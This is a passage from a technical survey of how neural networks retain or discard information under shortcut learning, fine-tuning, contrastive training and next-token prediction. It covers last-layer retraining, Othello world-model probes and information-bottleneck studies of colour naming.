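The network in the bottom row was shown no waterbirds on land during this training, and it usually misclassified birds on misleading backgrounds. On images with no background, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data.

The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's features. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced it with a new one fitted to held-out images, with equal numbers from each group, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The two smallest of the four groups have 133 held-out images each, so a balanced sample has just 532. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on typical images.

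The method also worked on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the training images show blond men. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gains were smaller for BERT, a language model, which improved from 55.6% to 70.1% at detecting toxic comments and from 65.9% to 74.7% at judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

On Waterbirds, the network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. It apparently processed the bird and the background almost separately and added the results in the last layer. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that separate groups of neurons represent shortcuts and intended features. They report that retraining works mainly by reducing the last layer's weights on the shortcut group.

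### Networks with 0% accuracy

Dominoes, images from Shah and colleagues' study of simplicity bias, are a harder test. The top half of each image, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the shortcut. The bottom half determines the label. Depending on the dataset, it shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on these images from scratch. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks followed it even when it was wrong, so worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer on the same networks could still tell 7 from 9 with 99% accuracy. When the top half matched in 99% or 95% of the training images, a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three datasets.

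This doesn't prove that the networks learned the intended feature in training, since features that help to read a 0 or a 1 may also be useful for other pictures. To check, the researchers trained baseline networks on the top halves alone and then fitted new last layers for the bottom halves. These networks scored 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. When the shortcut was perfect, the original clothes and vehicle networks scored about the same as the baseline, so they may have learned nothing specific to the intended feature. The original digit network did better, at 99%. Once 1% of the training images were exceptions to the shortcut, the networks beat the baseline on all three datasets.

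A five-class version of Colored MNIST shows the effect of exceptions in more detail. Each class is a pair of digits, such as 0 and 1, and has its own colour. The digit always gives the correct label, unlike in the original dataset.

| Training images where the colour matches the label | Worst-group accuracy before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
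| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

The same kind of network scored 94.5% when colour was unrelated to the label. Between 80% and 95%, the network's own accuracy fell by more than half, but the digit remained almost as easy to read from its last hidden layer. As with the clothes and vehicles, general-purpose features may account for part of the 77.3%.

### The contribution of pretraining

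The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained one from scratch, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and a new last layer raised it only to 53.9%, little better than guessing. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a last layer to an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and it scored 88.2%. With a larger network and a larger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the same bird species, the score was 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it.

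The Waterbirds result mostly shows that training with a shortcut does not destroy features that a network already has. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. CelebA is better evidence that networks can learn the intended feature alongside a shortcut, because a network trained from scratch on it improved from 39.8% to 85.0%.

Retraining the last layer also helped explain why some methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts work. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss, which requires knowing the group of every training image. On Waterbirds, it scored 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After the last layer of both networks was retrained, the group DRO network scored 90.0% and the ordinary network scored 91.1%. Izmailov and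 colleagues compared several such methods on six datasets, and after retraining the last layer, they found that none beat ordinary training by more than one or two points. They conclude that these methods mainly learn a better last layer, not a better representation.

Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, gave a similar result. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards. The penalty had reduced the last layer's reliance on the shortcut without improving the features.

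A new last layer isn't always enough, though. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the network that Kirichenko and colleagues tested classified images by shape in 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new last layer to images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave a rate of 81.4%.

### When the intended feature is noisier than the shortcut

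The bird in a Waterbirds image always gives the correct label, while the background is wrong 5% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that the success of retraining depends on this difference. In their linear model, the label equals the intended feature plus noise of variance a. During training, the shortcut equals the label plus noise of variance b, and after the shift it is only noise. The best predictor in training puts b/(a + b) of its weight on the intended feature and the rest on the shortcut.

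Imagine a network with a single hidden unit, which learns a mixture of the two in these proportions. A new last layer can rescale the mixture but can't separate it. If a = 1 and b = 4, the intended feature has 80% of the weight. Multiplying the mixture by 1.25 restores the feature to full strength and leaves only a quarter of the shortcut's noise, so the squared error is 25% above the minimum. If a = 4 and b = 1, the intended feature has 20% of the weight. Restoring it means multiplying everything by 5, which makes the shortcut's noise four times its original size and the error five times the minimum. (A last layer that settled for less than full strength could do somewhat better.)

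For networks with more hidden units, Ye and colleagues prove that when a is smaller than b, the error after long training is at most 1 + a/b times the minimum. When a is larger than b, they prove a lower bound on the error that can grow with a/b. In the original Colored MNIST, a is larger than b because the digit's shape is noisier than the colour in training, so the upper bound doesn't apply.

They tested the theory by flipping labels and measuring whether training improved on the ImageNet features the networks started with. On a version of Dominoes, training raised accuracy after retraining by up to 6.7 points when the shortcut was noisier, and lowered it by up to 12 points when the intended feature was noisier. On Waterbirds, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with exact labels but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% of the labels flipped. On CelebA, training still helped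 slightly with 10% flipped, even though the shortcut was wrong only 6% of the time, so the condition isn't a sharp threshold outside the linear model.

The Freeze then Train method selects some of the pretrained features without looking at the labels, freezes them and trains the rest as usual. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, it scored 92.4% after retraining, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. But freezing all the selected features and training none scored 93.1%, so at that noise level, learning from the labels added nothing useful to the representation.

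### Where in the network the damage lies

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much of the damage lies before the last layer. They divided each network into six consecutive blocks, with the final linear layer as the sixth. They trained one copy on clean data and another on data where nearly every image contained the shortcut, then built hybrids of the two.

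In one kind of hybrid, the early blocks come from the copy trained with the shortcut, and the later blocks train on clean data. Any extra error compared with the clean copy measures "forgetting", the loss of the intended feature in the early blocks. In the other kind, the early blocks come from the clean copy, and the later blocks train with the shortcut. If this hybrid makes fewer errors than the copy trained entirely with the shortcut, the difference measures "encoding", how much the early blocks of the shortcut-trained copy had helped it use the shortcut.

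An 18-layer network had an error of 2.1% on Waterbirds after training on clean data and 18.2% after training with the shortcut. Training only the final layer on clean data removed 67% of the increase, lowering the error to about 7.5%. Across three datasets and four architectures, this share ranged from roughly 62% to 89%. By this measure, most of the increase in error occurs because the network has the information it needs but doesn't use it.

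Most of the remaining loss was in the fifth block. Training the last two blocks on clean data removed at least 91% of the increase in error for networks that started from ImageNet features, but only about 78% for networks trained on Waterbirds from scratch. This again suggests that pretraining protects the intended feature.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly forget the intended feature. "Shallow" is a loose description, because where the network encodes the shortcut depends on what the shortcut is. When the shortcut was a digit stamped in the corner of the image, a small vision transformer did 80% of the encoding in its second and third blocks. When the shortcut was a person's gender, all four architectures did about 60% of the encoding in the fifth block. No single block caused the whole problem, and the researchers doubt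 that one repair will suit every dataset and architecture.

### Are these representations minimal?

If the last hidden layer held only the network's answer, a waterbird mistaken for a landbird would have the same code as a real landbird, and no new last layer could separate them. If the layer held only the colour of the digits in the five-class task, a new last layer would do no better than chance, about 20%. The network that scored 0% on that task reached 77.3% with a new last layer, so its last hidden layer was far from minimal.

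The layer doesn't discard the shortcut either. In one of the Waterbirds networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained, a new last layer could identify the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. The bird alone determines the label, so a minimal sufficient representation would contain no information about the background in a balanced test set. Training had no consistent effect on how easily the background could be read from the layer. On CelebA, gender became harder to read in many of the networks, which is the closest these experiments come to showing compression of a shortcut.

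These findings cover convolutional networks, vision transformers and, less thoroughly, BERT. They concern wide hidden layers, so they don't contradict Nothnagel and Geiger's evidence of compression in layers of about ten neurons. The case that the intended feature survives is strong when the network is pretrained, or when the labels are exact and the training set has some exceptions to the shortcut. It is weak when the shortcut predicts every training label and the intended feature is much harder to learn, as with the cars and trucks.

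Retraining the last layer works because the layer before it contains more information than the network's answer requires. A bottleneck penalises this extra information, so a tight one can prevent retraining from working, as it would on the original Colored MNIST.

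## What is lost for tasks nobody trained for?

Suppose a wildlife park wants to reuse its cow-and-camel network to find sick animals. If cows and camels are sick equally often, the labels carry no information about sickness, and neither does a minimal sufficient representation. Ordinary networks don't learn minimal representations, though, so we can only find out by experiment how much information they lose.

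### Recognising foreign images

A classifier for colon tissue should refuse to classify a chest X-ray or a street sign. But every image in its training set showed colon tissue, so recognising colon tissue never helped it predict a label. Yang and colleagues prove that full compression therefore removes the features that identify the domain, x_d, if these are independent of the features that determine the class. The representation Z then contains no information about x_d, so I(x_d;Z) = 0, which they call domain feature collapse.

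The theorem describes the training distribution, but a detector of foreign images has to work outside it. An encoder could ignore all the variation between colon slides and still respond to a street sign differently than it does to any slide. So the theorem makes it plausible that the detector will fail, but doesn't guarantee it.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 11 datasets that each cover one domain, including satellite images, playing cards, leaf diseases and yoga poses. They held out a third of the classes and fine-tuned pretrained networks on the rest. They then tried to detect images from the held-out classes and from eight foreign datasets, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. Their measure is the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%, so a perfect detector scores 0% and guessing scores 95%. The table gives averages for DINOv2, a network pretrained on a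 wide range of images. (They leave out the rock photographs, which contain outliers such as a marble countertop.)

| Network | Detector | Foreign images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | Distance to nearest training images | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Fine-tuned | Distance to nearest training images | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuned | Confidence of the predicted label | 43.0% | 65.4% |
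| Both, one after the other | Distance to nearest training images | 3.2% | 65.2% |

The first two rows use the same kind of network and the same detector. Fine-tuning made the network better at detecting unfamiliar classes within the domain but much worse at detecting images from outside it. The remedy in the last row uses the original network to reject images from outside the domain and the fine-tuned network to assess the rest.

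Some of the failure comes from the detector. A fine-tuned 50-layer network trained on colon tissue scored 53.0% on foreign images when the detector used the network's confidence, but 12.5% when it measured how far an image's features lay from those of the training classes. (The paper's abstract attributes the 53% to handwritten digits, but it is the average over the eight foreign datasets. The figure for digits is 38.2%.) The features evidently held information that the confidence score didn't use. For food photographs, it seems more likely that the information was lost, because the distance-based detector still scored 52.1%, while DINOv2 without fine-tuning scored 0.6%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure I(x_d;Z) directly, and that a representation could contain domain information that their detectors use badly.

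### Better classifiers with less reusable features

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an older study, found a similar trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet's classes and accuracy on those of other datasets. The researchers trained 50-layer networks on ImageNet with nine different loss functions. The standard one, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest accuracy, 77.0%, and the others reached up to 77.9%. The researchers then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its last hidden layer for each of eight other datasets. The standard loss did best on most of them. Cosine softmax, one of the two most accurate losses on ImageNet, scored 36.7% at identifying car models, compared with 60.3% for the standard loss.

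They traced the difference to class separation, which is one minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images. It approaches 1 as each class shrinks to a point. Every alternative loss increased it, and across losses, higher separation went with worse transfer (a rank correlation of −0.93). Cosine softmax has a temperature setting that controls separation directly:

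| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Car models | Flowers | Cat and dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.24 | 62.9% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.56 | 45.1% | 82.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.77 | 25.7% | 63.2% | 89.3% |

Between the second and third rows, the classes became tighter and ImageNet accuracy stayed the same, but the features became much less useful for cars and flowers. The loss was smallest for the breeds, probably because 25 of the 37 are also ImageNet classes. The theory predicts this for a second task that shares information with the first label.

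Class separation measures distances, not bits, and a tight cluster can still contain detail that a linear classifier has trouble extracting. The damage was also mostly in the later layers. The losses produced similar representations through the first two-thirds of the network, and when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers on the new task, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss. They also found that the choice of loss affected accuracy on shifted images of the original classes much less than it affected transfer, so a representation can become worse for new tasks without becoming much less robust on the old one.

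### When another view replaces the label

Contrastive learning trains networks without labels. The training program makes two altered copies of each image, called views, for example by randomly cropping it and distorting its colours. The network learns to give similar representations to views of the same image and dissimilar ones to views of different images. Each view acts as the label for the other, so a minimal sufficient representation keeps only the information the two views share.

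Suppose one crop of a photograph shows a cow's ear tag and the other shows only its flank. Nothing about the flank predicts the number on the tag, so a minimal representation omits the number. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, proved a general version of this. If V₁ is the view the network encodes, V₂ is the other view and T is a later task, then a minimal representation Z satisfies

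I(Z;T) = I(V₁;T) − I(V₁;T|V₂)

The last term is the task information in V₁ that V₂ neither adds to nor replaces. A minimal representation loses all of it, while a sufficient one that isn't minimal can keep some. The proof assumes that Z contains nothing about V₁ beyond what V₂ reveals, which isn't always possible. In the hurried-labeller example, even the minimal sufficient representation kept 0.47 bits beyond the label.

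Nobody knows the later task during training, so Wang and colleagues reward information about the input in general, which is the opposite of a bottleneck. One version of their method makes the network reconstruct the image from Z, and the other pushes the representations of different images apart. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, then froze it and fitted linear classifiers. Adding reconstruction left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 85.8%, but raised it from 42.8% to 54.2% on flower species and from 92.4% to 95.8% on traffic signs. The gain on flowers may have been so large because colour helps to identify them, and SimCLR's random colour distortions remove it from what the views of an image share. Gains were smaller after training on ImageNet (from 93.5% to 94.5% for flowers), and too large a reward lowered accuracy again.

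The idea also worked for networks trained with labels. In networks trained on the CIFAR-10 classes, the second version raised accuracy on flowers from 46.1% to 53.2% and changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Superfluous Information in Contrastive Representation Learning*, argue that rewarding information in general also lets in noise. They penalise information that the representation keeps from one view of the data but that the other view doesn't share. The penalty's weights are adjustable, so some of this unshared information can be kept. They report better results than ordinary contrastive learning on several kinds of task, but the right weights depend on the task.

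### Images and captions

Other researchers want to remove unshared information. In *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025) study networks that learn matching representations of images and captions. They treat any information that an image and its caption don't share as a nuisance, and argue that it keeps the two representations from lining up.

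They first showed that contrastive training leaves much of the unshared information in place. They trained an image encoder together with an encoder for a list of the image's properties, such as shape, size and colour, but left one property off the list. A linear classifier could still remove between 7% and 77% of the uncertainty about the missing property, depending on the property and the dataset. These measurements suggest that a contrastive representation can be some way from minimal. Wang and colleagues had thought such representations were already close to minimal, because penalising unshared information hardly changed their accuracy.

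Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty on the squared distance between an image's representation and its caption's, the same kind of penalty that had made little difference for Wang and colleagues. Almudévar and colleagues derive it as an upper limit on all the information kept about the image, but it can only limit the part not shared with the caption, because the distance is zero for any two encoders that always agree, however much they keep. They tested the penalty on a system that writes captions and also matches existing captions to images. CIDEr measures how closely the written captions resemble human ones.

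| Weight of the penalty | CIDEr | Finds the right caption | Finds the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 | 64.2% | 52.3% |
| 0.03 | 92.6 | 63.9% | 52.1% |
| 0.1 | 93.0 | 63.0% | 50.4% |
| 0.3 | 90.5 | 59.6% | 47.1% |

This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem. Almost everything useful for writing a caption is in the caption by definition, so there is little useful unshared information to lose. Even so, the best improvement was 1.3 points, and matching got worse. Matching should also need only shared information, so the penalty was probably removing some of that too, as it did in their experiments with lists of properties.

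Almudévar and colleagues assume that the later task depends only on what the two inputs share. They point out that if captions describe everything about dogs except their colour, nobody can expect the text encoder to learn what "brown" means. *OVA-IB* (2026) makes the same assumption for more than two kinds of data. The assumption seems reasonable for captioning but not for a network that people will reuse for tasks they haven't thought of yet.

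### A test for world models

A sequence model, such as a language model, is trained to predict the next token, which might be a word or a move in a game. A minimal sufficient representation for this task merges any two situations that have the same probabilities for the next token. This is a reason to doubt that the training forces the model to represent the process behind the sequence, often called a world model, as many researchers hope.

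Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test called the inductive bias probe. It measures whether a network generalises according to a proposed world model when it learns something new from a few examples. For a board game, the states of the world model are the possible boards. The researchers label each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of moves with these labels, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 random labellings. If m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for a sequence x, and φ(x) is the state that x leads to, the two scores are

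R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures how well the network respects states, meaning it gives the same answer for two move sequences that reach the same board. D-IB measures how well it distinguishes states, meaning it gives different answers for different boards. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gives the same answer to every input has a perfect R-IB but the worst possible D-IB, so both scores are needed.

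They used a continuous-state version of the probe to study planetary orbits. A transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it on simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, it gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that had access to the true state.

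A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network can't infer the force on the planet from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two labelled forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so only the distance still varied. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses failed in much the same way.

### Merging boards with the same legal moves

Their next example is a walker on a line of five positions. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays put, choosing at random among the moves available. It can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5. To predict the next move, a network only needs to know whether the walker is at the left end, at the right end or in between. In the long run, storing this takes 1.20 bits on average, while storing the exact position takes 2.30. Predicting further ahead requires the exact position, because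 a walker at position 4 can reach an end in one step and a walker at position 3 can't.

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on this problem and on Othello, where two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The networks received only the list of squares played. After training, their top prediction was always legal in the line problem and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. The last two columns split the D-IB score for Othello by whether the two boards had the same legal next moves.

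| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

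Every network was worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves, but still scored well above zero, so it had not merged them completely. The same happened on the line, where positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. Even when the output was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the real board.

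The transformer did worst on the line. This may be because it can look back at all the earlier moves and count them again, while the other networks have to carry a running summary forward and so have more need to store the position.

The Othello evidence should be read with some caution. The probe used only ten-move openings. The researchers also report the split by legal moves only for pretrained networks, and boards with the same legal moves may be alike in other ways, so part of the gap might appear without pretraining. However, a transformer's overall D-IB in Othello was 0.84 without pretraining and 0.62 with it, while its R-IB was about the same. This suggests that learning to predict moves made the transformer more likely to merge boards.

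### Decoding the board

Other experiments seem to show that these networks do represent the whole board. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on sequences of moves, then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's hidden layers. Their nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes also worked if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% accuracy for a linear probe of this kind, and *MetaOthello* (2026) finds that such probes work for several variants of the rules.

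High accuracy could be misleading because many squares are easy to guess. A square nobody has played is empty, and a disc nobody has flipped belongs to whoever placed it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline that ignores flips. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" achieved 92% of the possible improvement over this baseline, so the network must have been tracking flips. A nonlinear probe for black and white achieved only 45%.

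Othello-GPT also uses the board to choose moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when researchers altered the hidden layers to flip a disc on the decoded board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. Trained on the full set of artificial games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard looked for a mapping that aligns one model's representations with another's, rather than probing individual squares. After mapping, the average similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the probe results.

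The similarity between the models seems to be weak evidence that they learned the board, because two models that both treated boards with the same legal moves as identical would also line up well. The models Yuan and Søgaard compared were also trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time on the artificial games, so their similarity can't show that they had all learned the board accurately. The probes and the altered boards are better evidence.

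### Why networks keep more than the next move requires

A network may need to represent a square even when the next move doesn't depend on it, because it is trained to predict every later token too. A disc that is irrelevant now may determine which moves are legal in five turns. If Y is the whole future of the game, a sufficient representation has to distinguish any two boards that could ever lead to different legal moves, which means nearly every pair of boards.

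A transformer's training doesn't enforce this fully, because the network can look back at the earlier moves when it needs them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) measures how strong the pressure is by dividing the gradient that shapes a feature at one position in the sequence into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next token. The second part, pre-caching, comes from later predictions that look back at this position. The third, circuit sharing, arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a circuit that learns to track a square at positions where this helps prediction will also track it at other positions.

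Researchers trained a transformer on Othello and added up how much each part moved the network towards its final representation of the board. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
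| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two parts are positive. The network therefore still learns these squares, but less well, and linear probes read them less accurately at every layer, especially the deeper ones. Rofin and colleagues present this as a refinement of Vafa and colleagues' finding. It explains why networks better learn the distinctions that matter for the next move and why probes can still recover much of the rest.

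Pre-caching also matters for text. On simple children's stories, small language models had an average loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 when Rofin and colleagues blocked the signal from later tokens. Features such as parts of speech were about equally easy to decode either way, so the models didn't need that signal to learn simple syntax.

The probes and the inductive bias test also measure different things. A linear probe is trained on many labelled boards and can find a feature even if it varies very little. The inductive bias test fine-tunes the network on 100 examples and measures which features it learns to use first. Suppose one number in the representation encodes the legal moves and varies ten times as much as one that encodes an irrelevant disc. Gradient descent on a linear last layer learns to use the first number a hundred times faster, because the speed depends on the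 square of the scale. A probe trained for long enough would recover both perfectly, but a briefly fine-tuned network would give similar outputs for boards with the same legal moves. Nobody has shown that this happens in Othello, but it would reconcile the results.

Vafa and colleagues found that raising the number of examples from 100 to 500 helped only partly. The transformer distinguished more boards, with its D-IB rising from 0.62 to 0.85, but it answered less consistently about the same board, with its R-IB falling from 0.70 to 0.58. Pretraining still clearly helped on practical tasks that depend on the board. When they fine-tuned transformers to judge which colour had more discs, the pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time and the one without pretraining 75.4%.

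## Do human concepts lie where compression would put them?

If human concepts are efficient compressions, a network that compresses well might learn them without anyone specifying them. Colour words are the best-studied case, because languages divide the same continuous range of colours in very different ways.

### Colour words

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, studied 110 languages of non-industrialised societies, plus American English. Speakers of each language had named the same 330 colour chips. The researchers modelled naming as a game in which a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener uses the word to work out the colour. A language with one colour word would be very simple but useless for this, while one with 330 would be precise but complicated. The best languages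 minimise

I(M;W) − β I(W;Y)

where W is the word. M is the speaker's mental image of the colour, modelled as a Gaussian blur centred on one chip, and Y is a particular colour drawn from that blur. The first term measures how complex the vocabulary is, and the second how much a word tells the listener about the colour.

Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that varying β does not produce coarser and finer concepts when the label is an exact function of the input. With the blur, M leaves some uncertainty about Y, so this problem does not arise. A single word is optimal up to β = 1, and the optimal vocabulary then grows with β until every chip has its own word.

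For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues found the β at which its vocabulary came closest to optimal. The remaining gap averaged 0.18, compared with 0.70 under a rival theory that measures complexity by counting colour terms. The categories also resembled the optimal ones, differing by an average of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.47 for the rival theory. These figures are for languages left out when fitting the model, so they are good evidence that colour vocabularies are efficient and differ mainly in how much complexity they allow. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach to other kinds of words.

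The researchers chose the relevance variable, Y, and built it from human perception. They placed the colours in CIELAB, a space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look, and set the width of the blur by how far apart colours must be for people to distinguish them comfortably. They also used the naming data, averaged over languages, to estimate how often speakers need to talk about each colour. So the result is that people's colour words are efficient given how people see colours and how often they need to talk about them. A network that compresses colours for some other purpose could divide them differently.

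*Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* compresses the average colour of an object in a photograph and uses a different Y, the type of object, such as an apple or a banana. The paper reports some success in finding colour classes, but also shortcomings. With this target, green and yellow would share a word if bananas were the only green or yellow objects.

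### Language models naming colours

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 language models to name the 330 colour chips in English, presenting the chips as numerical coordinates or as images. Many models used a simpler system than English speakers do. Larger models trained to follow instructions generally matched English usage better, and Gemini 2.0 and one version of Gemma 3 came close to it.

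Those two might have been imitating their training text, so the researchers ran a second experiment with made-up words. They assigned the words to colours at random, showed a model some examples and asked it to label all 330 chips. The prompts gave three numbers for each chip and never mentioned colour. A sample of the model's answers became the examples for the next round. Over several rounds, all four models in this experiment moved from random vocabularies to nearly optimal ones that were more like human languages. Only Gemini 2.0 matched the full range of complexity found in human languages, and the other three settled on simpler systems.

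This suggests that language models have some bias towards efficient categories, although nobody trained them on a bottleneck objective. Imel and Zaslavsky acknowledge that the source of the bias is unclear. The models may have recognised the numbers as colour codes, which are common online. When the researchers used CIELAB coordinates, which represent human perception better, even the best models struggled to match English in the English task. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models agree with people on typical colours but diverge on others, and that they name the same colour differently depending on the object.

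Networks can develop efficient vocabularies without learning from human text, though. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game, and the resulting vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This depended on the networks communicating in discrete symbols. But two vocabularies can have the same accuracy and complexity and still divide colours differently, so efficiency alone doesn't show that a network has learned human categories.

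### Do people compress less than language models?

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion using everyday categories such as furniture, fruit and birds. Their human data come from three 1970s psychology studies covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. People in those studies also rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

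They compared these data with the embeddings of more than 40 language models, meaning the lists of numbers that the models use to represent words. They sorted each model's embeddings into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm, and scored the clusters by

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster)

Here X is the item and C is its cluster. I(X;C) is the number of bits of information that the cluster provides about the item's identity, so it is low when there are a few large clusters. The second term, the distortion, is low when the items in each cluster have similar embeddings. A lower L counts as a better compromise between compression and meaning.

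With β = 1, the models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve more nuance and support flexible reasoning.

Their measure has no external label, as they acknowledge, so they use similarity within a cluster as a substitute for relevance. This puts human categories at a disadvantage, because k-means chooses clusters to reduce the squared distances in the second term, while human categories were not chosen to fit anyone's embeddings. The table shows how much this can matter, using four animals with invented one-number embeddings: robin 0, bat 1, cat 4 and dog 5.

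| Grouping | Bits stored | Distortion | L | Bits about whether the animal is a mammal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat; cat and dog | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Robin; bat, cat and dog | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 | 0.81 |

The first grouping is the one k-means finds, and it has a much lower L. But if the relevance variable is whether the animal is a mammal, the human grouping stores fewer bits and keeps all the relevant information. So a high L doesn't show that human categories are inefficient, because they may be efficient for purposes that the embeddings don't reflect. Colour words turned out to be efficient when the researchers supplied a relevance variable. A high L is also poor evidence of nuance, because a category whose members vary widely gives less information about each member.

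The typicality ratings are better evidence that the models miss finer distinctions. Shani and colleagues tested whether items that people rated as more typical had embeddings closer to that of their category name. For most of the models that generate text, the rank correlation with the human ratings was below 0.2. It reached 0.38 for BERT and 0.44 for Word2Vec, a much older and simpler method. But this test used the raw similarity between embeddings. Trained probes could recover typicality information that it missed, as they did in Othello with details of the board that were hard to detect in other ways.

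Models and people agreed fairly well on broad categories. Agreement averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The main text gives an average of about 0.45 for the input layer, but no model in the paper's detailed table of input-layer scores exceeds 0.29.) Across 13 models, L had no significant correlation with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

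### The natural abstraction hypothesis

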